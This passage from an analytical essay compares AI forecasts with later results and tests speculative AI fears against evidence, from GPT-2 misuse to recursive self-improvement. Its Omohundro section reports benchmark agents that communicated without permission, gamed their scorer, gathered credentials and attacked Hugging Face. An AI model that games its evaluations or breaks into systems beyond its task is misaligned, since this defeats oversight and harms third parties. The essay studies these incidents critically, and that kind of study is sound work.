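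There is some evidence on whether speculation displaces present concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. This counts against Nordmann's view as far as public worry goes. It is much weaker evidence about research budgets or parliamentary time, because money or time spent on one problem can't be spent on another.

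Nordmann therefore has a good case for making speculative work compete with other work, but not for excluding it because its subject is remote. Some speculative work also competes less with other work because it is useful now. A method for detecting whether an AI system deceives its users would be worth having even if nobody ever builds an ultraintelligent machine, whereas a plan for dividing up the wealth of other planets is not needed yet.

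## How forecasts about AI have compared with results

Many forecasts about AI can now be checked. People have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. More recent forecasts are about scores on particular tests, and many of those results are known. Someone who distrusts all such forecasts can instead assume that things will stay as they are.

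### Dates for human-level AI

The best-known study of the older predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). It uses 257 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, that two researchers had gathered from the literature. Ninety-five of these gave a date for AI about as capable as a person. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

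The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were frequent. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about them. One is that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of it. The other, that AI is always about twenty years away, held up better. Of the 62 predictions attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

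That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the dataset had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. Kurzweil, Good and three other people therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

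| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but people who worked on AGI were twice as likely as AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. AI Impacts, which published Grace's correction, sees two plausible reasons for a bias towards early dates: optimists are more likely to become experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It still regards predictions about AI as "potentially fairly informative".

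The failed predictions partly support the no-change rule. Anyone who had said "not yet" every year from 1950 to 2012 would have been right every time. But that person could never warn anyone that AI was about to arrive, because they would still say "not yet" in the year it did. The failures are also weak evidence about predictions that had not yet come due. For example, a forecaster who said in 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2028 and 2037.

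Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at any. Experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI has either advantage. Like Popper, they considered new ideas much harder to predict than steady work, so a forecaster who predicts when AGI will arrive by extending a trend in computing power has to show that AGI needs no new ideas. In a later study of five famous predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and Óhéigeartaigh found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment.

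### The questions from 2022

The 2022 tournament provides a fairer test, because everybody answered the same questions. Of its 172 questions, 38 have now resolved. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
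| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four results were independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about 3 in 100,000. The results were surely not independent, since the same improvements in language models helped with all four, so neither group was as badly wrong as these odds suggest.

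The no-change rule would have failed on all four questions. Across all 38, which also covered weapons and climate technology, both this rule and one that extended the current trend beat the individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters also overestimated some technologies. The median expert thought that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, sixty times the actual amount. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

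Someone who assumed in 2022 that nothing would change would therefore have scored respectably overall but missed the progress in AI. Such a forecast does not help a government much if it needs to prepare for the cases where things do change.

Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall, so superforecasters must have done better on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so these results don't favour either side of the dispute over that risk.

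### The panel that followed

The institute now runs a panel on AI, LEAP, which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts and his own with the results up to October 2026.

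Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems. He forecast that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, but it solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again more than the average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July.

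In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd had argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, so this ranking favors his position, but he also lists his own misses. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He attributes many of his misses to this choice.

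The panel did expect AI to beat superforecasters at forecasting. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors, in both directions. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing it by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, and although nobody has formally validated the proof, Todd thinks the claim is probably right. If it is, the median survey forecast was about 28 years too late. *2025 in AI predictions* records an error in the other direction. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance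 that one of OpenAI's models would solve such a problem during 2025, and none did.

Many famous predictions about AI have failed because the dates they gave were too early. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has settled five forecasts and lists Musk's as one of four misses. The other three misses were forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only correct forecast was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal.

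These compilers look for "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be among the boldest, while a panel's forecast is the middle answer from people who were all asked the same questions. So the complaint that people exaggerate AI and Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated it can both be true, because they are about different forecasters.

### Extending a trend or assuming no change

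METR's time horizons allow a direct comparison between the no-change rule and extrapolation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes at 50% success. A month later METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If it doubles every *d* months, the forecast for *m* months later is

horizon = 60 × 2^(*m*/*d*) minutes

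A year later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, or 720 minutes. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule adopted in February 2025 | Forecast for February 2026 | How many times too low |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 minutes | 12 |
| Doubling every seven months | 197 minutes | 3.7 |
| Doubling every four months | 480 minutes | 1.5 |

Extrapolation did much better than assuming no change, but the published trend was still far too slow. To get from 60 minutes to 720 in a year, the horizon had to double about every 3.3 months. The four-month rule comes closest, and it roughly describes the faster pace since 2024 that Todd hesitated to rely on. A forecaster who extends the trend therefore has to decide which years to measure it from, and in early 2025 the longer record was a sensible choice.

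The measurements are uncertain too. METR revised its data in March 2026 and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Lowering the 12-hour estimate by 20% would give 576 minutes, which is still nearly ten times the no-change forecast and nearly three times the seven-month one. METR also warned in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and 12 hours is under that limit, but not by much.

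Newsroom America reports that the tasks Kinniment and colleagues added in November include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Astra came out seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, so the seven-month doubling rule would have predicted a horizon of 24 hours and the no-change rule 12. If a work week is 40 hours, extrapolation was again closer. The comparison is rough because METR did not use the same tasks for both models.

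Professional and serious amateur forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster admits that their mid-January prediction for the horizon at the end of the year already looked clearly too low by early March.

### The same agents at work

Naam objects to these curves because test scores don't measure how well agents do real jobs. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure allows for faulty tools and tasks that researchers described badly. Estimates of METR's 80% horizon, inferred from the models' general test scores, are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. METR had expected some gap, since its task times come from generally skilled programmers and a specialist may be up to ten times faster,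 but a gap of 33 times is well beyond that.

He also finds that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Growth appears faster at a lower success rate. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours in October, up from 13% in March, when they completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. So the length of task they completed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend.

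Both findings can be right, because agents can now do much longer tasks some of the time but still aren't dependable on short ones. Naam's figure is more useful to an employer who wants to stop checking agents' work. The other finding may matter more to someone asking whether AI could speed up research, since a researcher can start several attempts and keep the one that works. Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

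### AI 2027, graded by its authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) made more checkable claims than any earlier scenario of its kind. It describes a fictional company that automates its own research and develops superintelligence during 2027. The team, which included Alexander, the blogger who argued with Cowen about uncertainty, extended trends, ran wargames and consulted experts. They wrote the story one period at a time, then scrapped it and started over.

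Eli Lifland and his co-authors on *AI 2027* considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but each thought it would more likely than not take longer. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains why the scenario is so detailed. A vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one contains specific hypotheses that people can examine, even if each is unlikely. It is therefore fair to ask how far off a scenario was and in which direction, but not to judge it by whether everything in it happened.

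In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own predictions with results. For each quantity, it divided the actual pace of change by the pace it had predicted, so 100% means on schedule. Overall, it estimated that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That average covers very different results. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the way. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they predicted. They gave the time horizon two grades because a graph they had shared contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the curve in that graph predicted, but 104% as fast as a typical curve from their actual model predicted.

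The average also depends on how the authors combined the grades. If each of the 15 predictions counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They averaged by category instead, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power and they did not want these to dominate. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, although they admit that some were easy. Their account of how companies train a model to follow a written list of rules was already true when they published it. They overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which they had put at three to nine months and now put at two months at most.

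In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70–90%, and the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used about 75%. The project had removed the older predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the SWE-bench result. It also listed new misses: China had not merged its AI projects into one, the leading companies were not as secure as the scenario said, and public interest in AI had not risen in the survey the project had chosen to measure it.

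The forecasters graded their own scenario, so they had an interest in a good grade. They did publish the individual grades and point out their own error, so a critic can redo the calculations. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on their grade rather than grading it himself.

The model behind the dates has fared worse than the scenario. The blogger titotal criticised it in 2025, mainly for one version in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.4 and the one after that 4.86, and all the later doublings together fit into a limited time:

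6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within five years, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. titotal objected that much of the result depended on this assumption, which had little support in the data.

The authors now say something similar themselves. AI Futures Project concedes that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts, since people disagree about whether the doublings will speed up and nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. The milestone they forecast is an Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They now give more weight to how much AI speeds up the company's programmers. If the speed-up is *u* today, and the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles every *d* months, then it reaches 20 after

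*d* × log₂(19 ÷ (*u* − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. But he thought the speed-up could be as low as 1.04, a figure from a METR study. Starting from that figure, the same formula gives about 44 months, or the spring of 2030. Readers can see that the two-year difference comes from the speed-up, which nobody has measured well.

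### Dates that move

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their expected dates later during 2025, as progress fell behind their scenario. Then, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

Forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI to arrive later than it does in the scenario. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026 the combined forecast of about 2,000 people was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The scorecard adds that the median expert forecast had moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years, although definitions of AGI varied.

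Forecasters who learn from evidence have to revise their dates, though critics sometimes treat a revision as an admission of failure. A date that always recedes does indicate failure, because nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. By that standard, the AI Futures Project's record looks reasonably good. The long shift from 2060 to 2033 looks worse, because repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the experts reacted too slowly to each piece of news.

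METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 surprised specialists. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's range starts at 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's.

The AI 2027 scenario does rather well in this comparison. It predicted that AI would speed up AI research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively judged, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.8. A self-assessment earlier in the year had marked the scenario down on this measure. However, METR's estimate may be too high. Infobae reports that METR cautions that its index covers only tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for the comparison, may have been unusually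 slow.

### From test scores to social upheaval

The forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were mostly right about the economy. Todd and most of the others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Assuming that little would change has worked well on those questions. Even a correct forecast of AI's 94% score on FrontierMath would have been a poor basis for predicting mass unemployment by the autumn of 2026.

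Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect AGI late because they consider tests a poor measure of progress towards it, not because they expect test scores to rise slowly. A quick rise in scores would not count against that person's AGI forecast.

The link to extinction is weaker still, and Bayes' rule shows how weak. An observation changes the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio between how probable the observation was if the hypothesis is true and how probable it was if the hypothesis is false:

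new odds = old odds × (probability if true ÷ probability if false)

If fast progress on tests were twice as likely in a world where AI eventually kills everyone as in one where it does not, the superforecasters' 2022 median would rise from 0.38% to about 0.76%, and the experts' from 3% to about 5.8%. The two groups would still differ by a factor of nearly eight. If fast progress was just as likely in a world where people can control very capable systems, neither figure should change. Nobody has measured the ratio between these likelihoods, and the tournament's results give no reason to think it is large.

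The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that would favour the experts' view of when AGI arrives, but people could still disagree as much as before about whether anyone can control it.

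## Feared dangers that were later tested

Unlike forecasts of test scores, warnings about AI seldom come with a date on which they can be checked. To test one, somebody has to work out what people would see if it were right, and then look for it. Researchers and companies have now done this for several dangers that were pure speculation when first described.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. It then released the larger versions one at a time, in May, August and November, and looked for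 misuse between releases.

Malicious code built on GPT-2, or signs of a campaign that used it, would have supported the fear that people would misuse the model. OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to it, and its own staff watched websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. The staff mostly found people talking about misuse, which OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted. A few people announced plans to misuse GPT-2, but those who discussed it showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussions had declined by May. After nine months OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse and released the full model.

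This evidence counts against the fear that amateurs would quickly turn GPT-2 into a weapon. It is weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, who do not plan in public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with such models. The delay in releasing GPT-2 may also have prevented some misuse, but probably not much, since a group of students published a similar model before OpenAI released its own.

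Solaiman and colleagues wrote that GPT-2 was hard to abuse because nobody could easily get it to produce convincing messages consistently unless a person checked them. They expected somebody eventually to build an easy-to-use public tool for producing text at scale, and called this a substantial threat whose date they could not predict. Such tools are now ordinary products, so the 2019 findings about GPT-2 hardly apply to its successors.

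Casado writes that far more powerful successors have been in use for years with minimal effects on the threat landscape. He also says that nobody has seen "a single meaningful example" of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) skewing the 2024 US presidential election. He cites no study of voters, so this is an observer's impression. It still has some weight, because the losing side and the press would have had every reason to publicize an example if deepfakes had openly swung the election.

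A small effect would be much harder to find. Suppose that in a close race a fake recording changes the vote of one in a hundred people who hear it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need to compare about 39,000 people who heard the recording with 39,000 similar people who did not. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and some elections are decided by less than one. A count of successful fakes would also miss the harm if voters stopped believing genuine recordings. Casado's observation therefore counts against the fear of obvious disruption in 2024, but leaves open whether deepfakes had smaller effects.

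### A beginner in the laboratory

Fears about biology also infer what people can do with a model from what it can write. Language models outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, which led researchers and officials to worry that a chatbot might help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A direct test would give some beginners a chatbot and others only the internet, then compare how many in each group succeed in a laboratory.

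Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were chosen at random to have access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could search the web but not use AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

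| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completion rate that specialists and superforecasters had forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but nine successes are too few to conclude much. Its completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the beginners' chances by three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect about two times in three.

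The forecasters clearly overestimated how many percentage points AI would add to the completion rate. They expected 15, but a rough calculation from the results puts the true difference between a 9-point decrease and a 6-point increase. However, they also expected AI to multiply the rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval. Beginners did much worse at this work than the forecasters expected, with or without AI, so the trial could not settle how much AI helps.

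Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI users were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and grew cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it deserves less trust than the measure they registered in advance.

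The participants' experience may explain why written tests are a poor guide. The models often gave wrong details in one of the core tasks, and beginners may miss errors that an expert would spot at once. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells more easily by watching than by reading. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

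The trial did not settle how much danger comes from skilled people or from newer models. The newest model tested dated from August 2025, and its successors were in use by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks. An association of AI companies helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

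Repeating the trial with current models would require more people. At completion rates this low, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. They would also have to work fast, because if a trial takes a year to organise, run and publish, the models it tested will be about a year old when the results appear.

### Subgoals that nobody assigned

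The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to pursue the same few subgoals, such as acquiring resources and protecting itself. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and make copies of itself, because doing so would serve its goal.

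The prediction would gain support if capable systems sought access or resources that nobody had told them to seek, and lose support if they simply failed or stopped when stuck on a hard task.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into practice software. The company meant them to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

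Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they were looking for a general way to fool its automatic scorer. METR concludes that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

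Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and Omohundro had named breaking into other machines as something to expect. OpenAI says some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. The company calls this a "warning shot". Tunguz, an investor, cited Omohundro's paper when discussing the incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recalls exercises the institute ran in April and June 2025 about an AI company that loses control of its systems.

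Omohundro's prediction fits only in part. OpenAI describes agents that sought access and information, but not agents that copied themselves or resisted being turned off. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) own summary of the inquiry, describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. A defender of Omohundro can answer, perhaps rightly, that a system protects itself only while this serves its goal, and that these agents had taken on the group's goal. But the theory can then explain both self-protection and self-sacrifice, so it can't be used to predict either unless its defender states the goal beforehand.

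Riemer and Peter (2026), of the University of Sydney, blame the engineering. They write that the models are doing "exactly what we built them to do", very fast, and sometimes in ways that nobody remembered to prevent. According to the Israeli news site Srugim, they object that talk of a rogue agent shifts responsibility from engineering and management failures to the technology itself.

OpenAI supplies a good deal of evidence for this view. It had not applied all of its public products' safeguards to the test. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if they had turned it on for the test. One team had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the managers who responded to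 a security incident in early July did not know how important that discovery was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

Both accounts can be true, since Omohundro was writing about systems designed without special precautions. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. If Omohundro is right, pursuing almost any difficult goal leads to such behaviour. However, OpenAI found that during one of the model's training runs, agents had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways and been rewarded for it. It also believes that they learned to cooperate without permission because it had trained other agents to work in teams. If these two habits explain the attack, different training could prevent another one, and the attack provides much less support for Omohundro's general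 argument.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies. These support the general argument but don't settle it, because the companies train their models in similar ways. METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" lay behind the worst incidents and how training and deployment gave rise to them. It would be useful to give the same impossible tasks to two versions of a model, only one of which had been rewarded for cheating.

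Some of the public argument has been about vocabulary. VUB, a university in Brussels, published a criticism of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Omohundro's prediction is about what systems do, which investigators can check against the records, and it doesn't require the agents to be malicious or to form a civilisation.

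METR's records were extensive but incomplete. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine. The team relied heavily on AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. One team member, Cotra, already feared that AI might overpower people. OpenAI's report drew partly on the team's work, so its agreement with METR is not fully independent confirmation.

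The incident is also poor evidence for the larger fear that such systems will defeat humanity. The agents were taking a hacking test under reduced safeguards and hacked more than anyone had asked them to. When staff noticed, they stopped the agents. But the incident is strong evidence against the assumption that an AI agent would stay within its task because it has no desires of its own.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

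I. J. Good was certain that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. For decades nobody could test even the first step of this argument, because no machine contributed much to AI research. Coding agents now do, and economists have worked out what an explosion would require.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress in AI that keeps getting faster even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. No company is likely to freeze both in order to find out. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three quantities:

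strength = *r* × *e* × *c*

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. The quantity *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and *c* is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Progress speeds up by itself if the product of all three is above 1, and slows if it is below 1 unless companies keep adding people or chips.

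Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1 and *c* at about 6.5, so AI progress is self-sustaining only if *e* exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when the company's best model scored 16 points lower, studies had not clearly shown any gain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore roughly estimate *e* at 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. By this estimate, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain in productivity.

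The 9% is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and labour is only one input to research, so a fourfold gain for engineers means a smaller gain for research as a whole. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point.

The 15% is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of efficiency. If everything else stays the same, these change the threshold considerably:

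| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the same 9% would be enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. With a gain of 4% per point, no estimate in the table would be high enough. The published figures therefore favour the view that AI progress is not self-sustaining, but they do not establish it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

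Even a real acceleration might soon end. Suppose training a model has two parts that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that part free, the total cost would fall only by half, and further progress would depend on the part AI cannot improve. The faster progress might also be confined to tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and affect the rest of the economy much less.

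The speed of AI progress is the wrong sign to watch for an intelligence explosion, though people often use it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-reinforcing loop. A company can improve its models quickly by doing a great deal of research, even if the feedback is weak. Strong feedback can also take time to show, since researchers need to build each new model and put it to work before it can help with the next.

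Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, whereas METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at the company had about doubled. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because METR's estimate was uncertain and a faster pace has to last before it counts as sustained. But even a lasting doubling would not show that progress had become self-sustaining, unless researchers could separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff and more chips.

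AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The researchers found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. OpenAI has said only that the part of its research computing that goes to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

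The claim that AI can contribute to AI research was speculation when Good wrote, but it now has considerable support. The intelligence explosion he described remains untested. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters assessed a more modest prediction, that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%.

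### Stating a fear before testing it

Later data weakened some of these fears and supported others, but in at least two cases there would have been little data if nobody had speculated. Hong and colleagues probably would not have paid 153 beginners to spend a summer in a laboratory if nobody had suggested that a chatbot might teach them to make a virus. OpenAI searched forums for misuse of GPT-2 because its staff had already described the misuse they feared.

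Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack on it, so the attack would have come to light without Omohundro. His early speculation was useful instead because he published it 18 years beforehand and so could not have fitted it to the event. He did not say when his prediction would come true or how capable a system would have to be, which makes his success less impressive than a correct forecast with a date.

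These four cases cannot show how often fears about AI come true, because they were not chosen at random. Choosing cases that have data leaves out dangers that develop slowly or are too expensive or dangerous to test. Famous cases are also more likely to be chosen, since people remember a break-in by 700 agents more readily than a warning that came to nothing. A fairer test would take a list of fears written down at one time, such as those in OpenAI's 2019 report, and track each one for the same number of years.

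## Whether governments may act before the evidence is in

A legislator who acts on a speculative fear limits what other people may do, while a researcher who tests one risks little more than her own time and money. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes that no AI system had yet caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after opponents campaigning against it had repeatedly appealed to evidence.

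### California's SB 1047

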